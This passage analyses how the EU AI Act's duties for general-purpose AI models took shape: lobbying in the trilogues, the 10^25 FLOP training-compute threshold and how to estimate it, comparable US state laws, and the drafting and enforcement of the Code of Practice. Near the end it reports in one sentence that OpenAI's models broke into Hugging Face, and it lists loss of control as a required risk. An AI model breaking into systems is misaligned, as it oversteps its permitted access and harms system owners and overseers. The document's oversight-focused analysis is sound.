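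The last round of talks made some of the rules stricter. The presidency's November draft had set the compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times higher than in the December deal, and had not mentioned adversarial testing, or red-teaming. Wang describes the deal as a further retreat, which is true compared with Parliament's position but not compared with the November draft.

Outside testing is the hardest item in the table to classify. The Future of Life Institute (2023) repeated its request for third-party assessments when the trilogues began, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed evaluation by outside experts. The final Act lets developers do all their own testing. It partly meets the request because it allows the AI Office to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but does not require it to.

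Researchers concerned with catastrophic risk probably got more from the final text than those concerned with present harms. The heaviest duties fall on the most capable models. Recital 110, which is not binding, lists weapons, loss of control and models that copy themselves among the risks to consider, although it also lists bias and disinformation. Parliament had proposed a duty to check training data for bias, but the final text requires developers only to describe, where applicable, how they looked for it. The Act also calls for evaluation by "standardised protocols", which is close to what AI Now had warned against. But AI Now got what it wanted on disclaimers, since a developer cannot avoid the duties on models by ruling out high-risk uses.

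### Why the rules took this form

Wang tries to explain why the EU resisted American companies until June 2023 and then gave way. The thesis tests three possible reasons for the start-ups' success: private access to their own governments, better arguments or tactics, and greater credibility. Wang rejects better arguments or tactics because Google and Mistral argued similarly about European competitiveness and used similar tactics. Private access has more support. Aleph Alpha met repeatedly with German ministers, and Mistral had similar access in France, while Wang found few records of American companies lobbying national governments directly.

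Wang concedes that the start-ups offered less technical information than Google or OpenAI, but argues that ministers trusted them anyway because they were European. This is plausible, though the evidence is mostly that ministers and start-ups said similar things.

Ministers may also have wanted to help these companies before anyone lobbied them. In April 2023, two months before Aleph Alpha's run of meetings began, an internal memo at the German economy ministry recommended making the ministry more visible in AI, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The group also cites suggestive evidence about Stanislas Polu, the founder of the French start-up Dust, who attended a dinner with President Macron along with Mistral. Polu boasted afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the state make an announcement based on it the next. Mistral's chief executive later called the final Act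 "perfectly manageable", which suggests he was satisfied with the result but doesn't show that his company caused it.

The American companies also lost less completely than Wang suggests. By October 2023 Microsoft had accepted separate tiers and was asking for a compute threshold to distinguish ordinary foundation models from advanced ones. The final Act has such a threshold. Microsoft announced an investment in Mistral in February 2024, and some members of Parliament asked whether the start-up had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. Corporate Europe Observatory reports the suspicion but no direct evidence for it.

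Wang's thesis lists no research groups among the main participants, and its detailed tracing starts after the French presidency had already brought general-purpose AI into the Act. It therefore offers much more evidence about why the duties shrank than about why they existed.

Uuk makes the opposite omission in his July 2026 account. He writes that FLI and others identified the problem in 2021, the Council began to act on it, and ChatGPT then made it "politically impossible to ignore". The dates support this order of events. But he describes institutions adapting to new technology without mentioning the three-country paper or the month in which they nearly dropped the rules, going straight from Parliament's position to the December agreement. He also has an interest in crediting early warnings, since his own organisation gave one.

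ChatGPT is the most likely reason that Parliament went so much further than the Council. Parliament might have written some rules for foundation models anyway, because the Council's position would have brought the subject into the trilogues. But it is hard to believe Parliament would have written such detailed rules, or resisted the companies for so long, if voters had never heard of the technology.

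Researchers' claim to have influenced the Act is strongest for the period before ChatGPT, when few other people were interested. They had described the problem nine months before the French text appeared, and FLI had submitted legal wording by the month it came out. But the Council could have reached the same position through its own concern for small businesses. No phrase in the drafts can be traced to FLI alone, and the French presidency has not said publicly whose advice it took.

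## The training-compute threshold in EU and US law

The December 2023 deal put the AI Act's heaviest duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. American lawmakers have mostly used a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶. Researchers had been proposing such thresholds since at least the spring of 2023. Their proposals included numbers, so they are easier than usual to compare with the law.

### The case for compute

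A legislator who wants to regulate only the most dangerous models has to identify them, ideally before release. Testing what a model can do would be the most direct way, but the developer has to train the model first, and experts still disagree about which tests to use. Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is a cruder measure that is available earlier. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al.) compares it to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed.

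The main argument for a compute threshold is that models trained with more compute have generally performed better, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or it behaves in unintended ways. Developers can't easily avoid the threshold, because using much less compute normally produces a weaker model. Companies can work out whether the law applies to them, and outsiders can check the figure afterwards. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies, and that probably helped persuade politicians to support it.

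Some large developers liked the idea too. In May 2023 Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today", and OpenAI suggested a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute. But in an October paper on the AI Act, Google (2023) called thresholds based on compute or user numbers unsuitable. It wanted binding rules only for general-purpose systems used in high-risk applications, and a code of practice for the most advanced models.

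### How to estimate it

For the type of model behind most chatbots, the standard estimate is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

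A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is well above the EU threshold and a little over a third of the US one. The example is close to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Pistillo and colleagues list among the models above 10²⁵. Developers choose both numbers before training starts, so they can do this calculation in advance.

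The other common method is to calculate compute from the hardware and the training time. Suppose a company trains on 16,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and in practice gets 40% of that speed. The cluster then performs 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reaches 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in about 65 days.

Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only that fraction. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Counting all trillion parameters would wrongly give 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

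### From 10²⁷ to 10²⁵

The thresholds that researchers proposed in 2023 differed by up to a factor of a thousand. Pistillo and colleagues have collected many of them. In April, RAND's Jason Matheny told a Senate subcommittee that developers should report training runs above 10²⁷ operations. His colleague Jeff Alstott suggested 10²⁶ to another subcommittee in September. The same month, The Future Society, a think tank, published a tiered scheme for the AI Act with a possible ban on developing models above 10²⁶. In October, two researchers proposed a moratorium starting at 10²⁴.

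The disagreement was partly about the threshold's purpose. Training GPT-4, the best-known frontier model of the time, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore have applied only to future models, while 10²⁴ would have applied to several already on the market.

Executive Order 14110, which RAND staff had helped to draft, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in October 2023. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because a specialised model may help someone design a pathogen even if it is not large.

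In the EU, the lower end of the range came from Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), a research group on global catastrophic risks. In *RCG Position Paper*, Bas (2023) asked the negotiators to create a separate class of frontier models with stricter duties, and suggested an initial threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, which only seven models exceeded at the time. Bas thought that these models might already be risky enough to deserve attention, and that a lower threshold would be harder to enforce. However, the paper's draft clause gave no number and left the authorities to set the threshold.

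Bas acknowledged the idea's weaknesses. The cost of compute was halving roughly every 30 months, performance on some tasks did not follow compute closely, and narrow systems for drug discovery or malware could be dangerous with far less compute. He therefore wanted regulators to use other benchmarks as well.

The European Commission circulated a compromise on foundation models on 19 November, according to *EU AI Act update latest developments and potential roadblocks ahead* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2023). Pistillo and colleagues cite a press article from 20 November as a sign that the threshold then under discussion was above 10²⁶ FLOP. The first firm evidence is the Spanish presidency's text of 28 November, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). That text presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities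 if its training compute exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, and that it had a significant effect on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. If a model met either condition, its provider would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks.

The final Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The figure of 10,000 business users remains only as one of the Annex XIII criteria that the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model itself. Governments also lost some control over future changes. The presidency wanted the Commission to update the thresholds through implementing acts, on which national officials vote. Under the final text, the Commission uses delegated acts, which it adopts on its own and which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

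The threshold last changed in the nine days after the presidency's text, when it fell by a factor of ten to 10²⁵. A press article of 7 December, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, already gave the lower figure. According to Agence Europe, the negotiators settled the rules on general-purpose AI in the first 22 hours of the final trilogue, which began at 3pm on 6 December. The public record does not show who asked for the lower figure, what reasons they gave, or whether they offered anything in return.

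One plausible reason is that 10²⁶ would have left the systemic-risk category empty. Parliament had wanted duties for all foundation models, so rules that applied to none would probably not have satisfied its negotiators. A threshold of 10²⁵ covered GPT-4 and perhaps a few others. None of the models that commentators named at the time was European, which may have made the figure easier for France and Germany to accept. The figure is also midway, in powers of ten, between ORCG's proposal and the presidency's, but that is not evidence that anyone chose it as a compromise between the two or had read ORCG's paper.

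ORCG's recommendation of a compute-based category was adopted, but the figure it proposed was weakened. The adoption is only weak evidence of ORCG's influence, because Microsoft and the White House had also backed compute thresholds by then.

### Too high or too low

The first criticism was that lawmakers had set the threshold too high. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, made it two days after the deal in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (Hacker, 2023). He knew of only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and "perhaps one or two other models" above 10²⁵. Models such as GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard would be subject only to the basic duties on transparency and copyright, which he called "extremely toothless". He wanted the Commission to lower the threshold to 10²⁴. To show that developers could afford this, he cited a study by The Future Society that put the cost of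 compliance for such models at roughly 1% of development costs.

Since then, most of the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. By July 2025, France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

The two sides partly disagree about what the threshold should measure. If it represents a fixed level of danger, it should fall over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If it is meant to pick out the most advanced models, it should rise as developers use more compute to train them. Bas described both effects in 2023. He expected regulators to be less concerned about older models as regulators came to understand those models and more advanced ones appeared.

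The wording of the Act supports the second reading. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission must amend the thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", according to the text of Article 51 on ai-act-law.eu. But many of the dangers that worry researchers do not depend on how a model compares with others. If a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could help someone make a weapon in 2024, it can still do so after better models have come out, unless somebody has found a defence.

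One proposed solution is to count "effective compute", which adjusts for progress in algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law could then set a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at 2023 efficiency. Pistillo and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to calculate this. The result depends on which performance test the regulator uses, and the adjustment would not reflect new safeguards.

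### What the count misses

A compute threshold can also misclassify models wherever lawmakers set it. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth a five- to thirty-fold increase in training compute. Recital 111 of the AI Act partly addresses this by counting the compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data before release, but not the compute a model uses to answer users' questions. Reasoning models can perform much better when they use more compute to answer, so two models with the same training compute may differ a lot in what they can do.

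Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, are particularly concerned about distillation, in which a large model helps to train a smaller one. The smaller model may keep many of the large model's abilities, and therefore its risks, while its own training stays below the threshold. They also think companies and officials will spend time arguing about FLOP when they could be examining the models. Amazon and Microsoft, which have an obvious interest in the outcome, were among the organisations that supported the project. The think tank that published the paper says they bear no responsibility for its contents.

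Meyers and colleagues consider the number of users a better simple threshold. It is easier to measure and harder to game, and it reflects how many people a faulty model could affect. But a provider does not know how many users a new model will have, so the threshold would often take effect only after release. It would also miss a model with few users, even if one of them wanted to use it to make a weapon. The Spanish presidency's draft had two triggers and would have covered both kinds of risk better than either threshold alone.

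Pistillo and colleagues accept most of these limitations but reply that the threshold should only be a first filter for selecting models to examine more closely, and that regulators should be able to update it. Executive Order 14110 came close to this, since it required developers of models above the threshold to do little more than report to the government.

The AI Act gives the threshold more legal weight. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has the duties for systemic risk unless it persuades the Commission that the model is an exception. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the provider can use evidence about the model's capabilities, but under Article 52 such arguments are meant to succeed only "exceptionally". The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The threshold is therefore a filter that officials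 can correct, but a provider caught by mistake has to do most of the work of showing that its model doesn't belong there.

### Researchers return to help with measurement

A law that relies on training compute needs an agreed way to measure it, and Pistillo and colleagues note that the industry had no standard for this. For the Joint Research Centre's study of training compute, the Commission turned to people who had worked on the subject for years. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the study, had proposed a compute threshold in 2023 and was also a co-author of the article by Pistillo and colleagues. Bas had cited research by Jaime Sevilla, another co-author of the study, to show that regulators could measure compute easily.

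Erben and colleagues discuss where the parameter and hardware methods become unreliable, and call for standard methods, especially for complex designs. Officials can check a company's declared figure by seeing whether the two methods agree. Finding an undeclared training run is harder, and the paper discusses whistleblower protection and monitoring of large computing clusters as ways to do it. The revoked executive order required owners to report such clusters, but the AI Act has no equivalent requirement.

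They also propose that a company should notify the Commission when it commits resources to the main training run, before the run begins. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines likewise require a provider to give notice within two weeks of when it expects to cross the threshold. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the reason given is that training takes "considerable planning", including allocating compute early.

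This is weak evidence that the study influenced the guidelines. Recital 112 of the Act, which predates the study, already contained the same words about planning. The guidelines accept estimates based on either parameters or hardware, but both methods were in common use before the Commission asked for descriptions of them. The Joint Research Centre's acknowledgement, though vague, is better evidence.

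The guidelines set two further thresholds. The first helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. The consultation draft set it at 10²² FLOP, and the final version raised it to 10²³ for models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. It is unclear whose comments, if anyone's, led to the increase. Meyers and colleagues explain that the Commission chose the figure to capture models with at least a billion parameters. By the formula above, a one-billion-parameter model would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, so many small models will fall below it. The threshold is only indicative, so a model that exceeds it but only transcribes speech, for example, is not general-purpose.

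Under the second threshold, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the example, a third would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which very few companies could afford.

The rule exempts thousands of small companies that adapt models for their own use, but compute is a poor measure of danger here. Hacker warned in 2023 that users can easily remove the safety measures from a model they have downloaded, and doing so takes a tiny fraction of the original compute. The consultation draft set a fixed and far lower limit, about a third of 10²² floating-point operations, but even that was probably too high to cover the removal of safety measures.

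### More models above the threshold

Most counts of models above the thresholds come from Epoch AI. These counts are partly estimates, because many developers no longer publish their training compute. The table combines Epoch AI's figures with those of other researchers.

| FLOP | Where the figure appears | Models above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²³ | EU guidelines, for general-purpose models | 2 in 2017; over 200 by mid-2024 |
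| 10²⁴ | ORCG's and Hacker's proposals | 7 in October 2023 |
| 10²⁵ | AI Act, for systemic risk | About 2 to 4 in December 2023; over 30 by June 2025 |
| 10²⁶ | Executive Order 14110 and state laws | None known in mid-2024; at least 1 by July 2025 |

The model in the last row is xAI's Grok 4, for which Epoch AI's estimate is about 5 × 10²⁶.

More recent reports of Epoch AI's figures conflict. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, reported that 12 notable models had crossed 10²⁵ FLOP by April 2026. A month later, its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gave a second-hand figure of more than 30 and said that the number had more than doubled. Such a jump in a month is unlikely. Epoch AI had counted over 30 publicly announced models the year before, so the 12 were probably only those that met its criteria for notable models. The true number by late 2026 is almost certainly well above 30.

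A category that lawmakers designed for a handful of models now covers dozens, and the Commission has been slow to respond. It planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025. Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported an update, along with a mechanism for providers to rebut the classification. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged it to act and tens more models would probably cross the threshold within months.

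The Commission put a review of the threshold on its list of priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But it postponed work on other criteria for designating models, according to an internal document reported in Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). Meyers and colleagues had expected the threshold to matter less as the AI Office developed such criteria, so the postponement will probably make it matter more. The threshold was also not among the initial areas of work that the Scientific Panel discussed in November 2026, according to the European Commission.

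The delay may be partly because Article 51 sets no review interval and requires changes only "when necessary". Pistillo and colleagues cite a study which found that US federal agencies were more likely to review a rule if the law gave them a clear interval, such as every two or three years. Erben and colleagues recommended regular review periods, but the Commission has not adopted a timetable, so this recommendation counts as ignored so far. The delay may also be political, because raising the threshold would release some companies from safety duties just as enforcement begins, while lowering it would anger France and Germany.

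### Revenue tests in the American states

American states have tried to keep their laws narrow by adding a cost test. California's SB 1047 originally covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The version that the legislature passed in 2024 also required the compute to have cost more than $100 million, according to Pistillo and colleagues. For fine-tuning a covered model, the thresholds were 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million. That compute threshold is 30% of the original, close to the one-third rule that the Commission later adopted, though both may just reflect a rough idea of what counts as a major change.

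Legislators add a cost test to a compute threshold because compute keeps getting cheaper. If a training run costs $100 million today and prices continue to halve every 30 months, the same run will cost $25 million in five years and about $6 million in ten. A law based on compute alone would gradually extend to companies with no legal department and very little revenue. But a law with a cost test would miss equally dangerous models once they became cheap enough to train.

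After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California replaced the cost test with one based on revenue, partly as a concession to smaller developers. Under SB 53, the heavier duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and New York uses the same revenue figure. Officials can check revenue more easily than the cost of a training run, and it better indicates which companies can afford to comply. But revenue doesn't measure anything about the model, so a laboratory with rich investors and no product could train one of the most powerful models in the world and still have only SB 53's lighter duties. In the EU, the same laboratory would face all the systemic-risk duties as soon as its model crossed 10²⁵, regardless of its income.

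## The EU Code of Practice, drafted by academics

Article 55 of the AI Act sets out the extra duties for models with systemic risk in four short points, without listing the risks to assess or specifying who should do the evaluating. The Code of Practice fills in these details in a safety and security chapter many times longer than the article. Officials asked outside experts to write the Code, so researchers could choose the wording themselves instead of having to persuade others to use it, as they usually do.

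### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The AI Office selected thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, who began work in October 2024 in four working groups. Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor, led the group on transparency and copyright. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna led the group on risk assessment, and Yoshua Bengio led the one on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who had moved to Stanford, led the group on how companies govern risk internally. The vice-chairs included Rishi Bommasani of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

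Around 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and workshops, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The AI Office counted 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. Respondents had two weeks to comment on the first draft, less than four weeks over Christmas for the second, and 19 days for the third. The chairs were also short of time, and warned readers of the second draft that some passages might be unchanged only because they hadn't got to them yet.

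Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs. The chairs announced extra workshops for civil society only in March 2025, for the last round. That round didn't produce a fourth public draft, so the public had no chance to comment on the last changes. The final text came out on 10 July, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

The chairs decided what went into the Code, with legal advice from the AI Office, and no participant could veto a clause. The AI Office and the AI Board of member states then had to judge whether the Code was adequate. If it wasn't, or if the chairs hadn't finished by August 2025, the Commission could have imposed its own rules. Companies could refuse to sign, and a code without OpenAI or Google would have been almost useless, so the chairs had a strong reason to take those companies' objections seriously.

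Several of the Code's drafters were working on similar documents at the same time. Bommasani was a lead writer of the expert report on frontier AI that California's Governor Newsom had commissioned, and Anka Reuel, a vice-chair of Schaake's group, contributed to it. Similarities between the Code and that report are therefore poor evidence that the EU and California reached the same view independently. Bengio was leading the International AI Safety Report, and the third draft of the Code quotes that report's definition of a "fully open" model and cites the report as the source. This is very clear evidence of influence, though the point is minor and Bengio worked on both texts.

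### External evaluation

The AI Act lets developers do all their own testing, but the chairs sought outside testing from the start. Under the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of models with systemic risk, by the AI Office or other suitable evaluators. The chairs did not specify who would count as suitable, and asked how the Code should allow for "the current immaturity of the industry".

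Some respondents wanted a stricter rule on outside testing, and others wanted it to be entirely voluntary. According to the chairs' summary in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, providers said that the evaluation industry was still too young for strict mandates and that outside testing might be unnecessary and onerous. They also said that the measure could lead to "a de facto pre-approval regime", in which a company would need an outsider's permission to release its model.

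The chairs made some concessions in that December 2024 draft. A company would need outside assessors for a risk only if it couldn't show that its model was no more dangerous than those already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. If it couldn't find an assessor, it could assess the risk internally and explain why. It could also reject an assessor's conclusions, as long as it recorded the disagreement in its report to the AI Office. That largely answers the third objection, since a company that can overrule its assessors doesn't need their approval.

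The objection that the industry is young is harder to judge. The same month, a survey of experts, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), found that 62% to 87% of them, depending on the type of risk, agreed that third-party audits before release would effectively reduce that risk. 98% considered such audits technically feasible. Bommasani was a co-author, so at least one of the Code's drafters knew these results well. But audits can be technically feasible even if there are too few auditors to examine every new model, which was the providers' complaint.

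In March 2025 the chairs widened the rule again. Under the third draft, which the AI Office published, independent assessors would examine a model "for all systemic risks identified" unless it was at least as safe as a comparable model already on the market, or safely derived from one. To count as similarly safe, the new model could not score higher on the relevant benchmarks or have any new abilities. In return, companies would have until November 2025 to find assessors and could reject any who wouldn't agree to protect trade secrets, even if that left no one to assess the model. Providers had also worried that the AI Office might do the assessing itself, so the chairs clarified that companies could choose someone else.

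The final wording is in Appendix 3.5 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. Companies will ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to the companies' own evaluations. The final version drops the grace period, but it also moves the rule from its own commitment to an appendix and limits it to model evaluations, whereas the March version covered the whole risk assessment.

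The final text is more specific about what evaluators should get. For most risks, it gives 20 business days as an appropriate time to design and run the tests. Where appropriate, evaluators should see the model's internal activity and written reasoning, and test a version with as few safeguards as possible. Testing that version matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out. After release, companies must usually give some outside evaluators free access, and may not retaliate against those who follow the rules. Companies normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days.

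Two exceptions remain. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The company makes that comparison itself, and the earlier model may have come out before the Code without any outside testing. This exception should rarely apply to a new frontier model, which will normally score higher than its predecessor. The second is for a company that searches early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone. It can go ahead, but must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

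The Code adopts the recommendation that outsiders should test frontier models, with exceptions, but the Act contains only a weaker version of it. A company that doesn't sign the Code can try to show that it meets Article 55 without any outside testing.

### The risks that companies must assess

The chairs also had to decide which systemic risks every signatory should assess. The Act defines these as risks specific to the most capable models, with large effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In the table, "optional" means a company may assess the risk, and "to be considered" means it must take the risk into account when deciding which other risks are systemic for its model.

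| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber offence | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| CBRN weapons | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Harmful manipulation | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Automated AI research | Required | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
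| Large-scale discrimination | Required | Required | Optional | To be considered |
| Privacy | Optional | To be considered | Optional | To be considered |
| Child sexual abuse material | Undecided | To be considered | Optional | To be considered |

The biggest change came in March, when the chairs took discrimination off the required list and made the other risks to fundamental rights optional. They wrote that some of these risks were serious, but that other parts of the AI Act or other laws such as the EU's rules on data protection and online platforms dealt with them better.

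The Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns for digital rights, objected a week later in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly covers fundamental rights, and that Recital 110 gives harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as examples.

Both sides have a reasonable legal argument. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced models, and far smaller models can discriminate or produce abuse images. On that reading, the chairs were right to leave these risks to other laws. But the recital, though not binding, names discrimination, so the legislators presumably thought that at least some discrimination by the largest models would qualify.

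Several of the drafters had worked on catastrophic risk, and their interests may have shaped the list. Those interests don't explain well why discrimination was cut when it was, because the same people had included it in the first two drafts. The AI Office may also have played a part. In a box in the second draft, it suggested that the list might belong in its own guidelines, because systemic risk had to mean the same thing for companies that didn't sign the code. The chairs did not say whether anyone had asked for the cut.

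Critics regained some of this in July. The March appendix was voluntary, but the final one is not entirely so. When signatories identify further risks from their model, they "will draw upon" a list of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material. The chairs also told companies to look for capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights.

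The Code still treats discrimination very differently from the four required risks. A company can't decide that any of those four is irrelevant, and it must define measurable levels of each risk based on what its models can do, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached. For discrimination, the company first decides whether the risk is systemic, and if it decides not, it has little more to do.

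Leaving a risk off the list doesn't remove it from the Act. When the Commission announced in July 2026 that enforcement would start, it included threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models would have to address (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Legislators have also dealt with abuse images separately. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that an amendment to the Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown, from 2 December 2026. The ban supports the chairs' argument that other rules could cover the problem, although it came after they had made that argument.

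### How safety frameworks reached the Code

The chapter's first commitment is to write a safety framework, an idea that came from outside government. In 2023 METR, then part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, developed what it called responsible scaling policies. Under such a policy, a developer would announce which dangerous abilities it would test for, and which protections it would need before it continued training or released a model with those abilities. If the protections weren't ready, it would stop. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, with advice from METR. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own versions within eight months.

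Governments took up the idea at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds at which a risk, without adequate safeguards, would be "intolerable". Six months later, the first draft of the Code asked for a framework with at least one tier at which risk "would be considered intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". The wording is distinctive enough that the similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence. Article 56 requires a code to take international approaches into account, which would explain it.

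In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos of SaferAI treats these company policies, which go by various names, and the Code's "safety and security frameworks" as the same kind of document. The documents are similar, but the Code adds duties that a voluntary policy can leave out. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework and estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk. At least once a year, they must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether they have followed it. They may release a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable.

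Campos also co-wrote *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which compares the Code in detail with what companies already did. The researchers searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and the reports that accompany new models, for passages that described something similar to each of the Code's safety measures. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

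This makes it hard to dismiss the Code as an academic invention that no company could follow. It could also mean that the academics contributed little, and that the Code mostly records what the industry was already doing. Stelling and colleagues did not set out to judge compliance, so their study can't settle that. A company may promise less in a relevant passage than the Code requires, and it may not do what its documents describe.

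The drafts offer some further evidence, but it is mixed. The chairs went further on external evaluation than providers wanted to accept, but ended up asking companies to publish less than many already did. The second draft required companies to publish their frameworks and model reports, with redactions, which the chairs called common practice in the industry. The third draft required publication only where it was necessary to assess or reduce risk, a change the chairs made to keep closer to the Act.

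RAND had published a scale of five security levels for protecting a model's weights from theft. The Code's third draft required at least level three, which is meant to stop well-resourced criminals and insiders but not states. The final text dropped this minimum and lets each company set its own security goal. That goal must still cover insiders and outside attackers other than states, so much of the substance remains. RAND's recommendation was weakened after the third draft, the last one made public, when outsiders could no longer see what was happening.

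For safety frameworks, research seems to have mattered most at the beginning. METR's proposal influenced what companies did, and by the time the chairs started writing the Code, they could present the idea as existing practice that the companies had promised governments to continue. That probably made it much easier to include than a new proposal would have been. Companies also had two years to adapt the idea to their own needs before any official text required it. California later put a similar duty into law.

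The influence has since gone in the other direction too. In August 2025, METR released a model framework that any developer can copy (METR, 2025). It is based mainly on the Code and secondarily on what the companies' own policies have in common.

### Signatories and enforcement

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews (2025) reported. He didn't give examples in that passage, but external evaluation is a plausible one, since the Act doesn't require it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

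Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, Euronews reported on 1 August 2025. Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha also signed, less than two years after lobbying against binding rules for models. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

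By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, and xAI, which had signed only part of it. Meta still had not signed, nor had the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. The safety chapter probably doesn't apply to many of the signatories, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, because it covers only providers of models with systemic risk. Researchers also use the Code to assess companies that never signed it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) assessed eight developers, including Meta and three Chinese companies, against the Code's appendix on external evaluation.

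Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. These were headed "Simple request for information", but Mätzler warns in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were harder to answer than the heading suggests.

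Some legislators want the office to be more active. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, according to Gao. OpenAI had signed the Code, which commits signatories to report serious incidents.

The drafters had foreseen some of these problems. On the day the Code came out, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter published a statement on what the Commission still had to do. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and they wanted the Commission to update the compute threshold before it covered hundreds of models. They also asked for a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, a unit to follow technical developments, and 100 staff for the office's AI safety unit.

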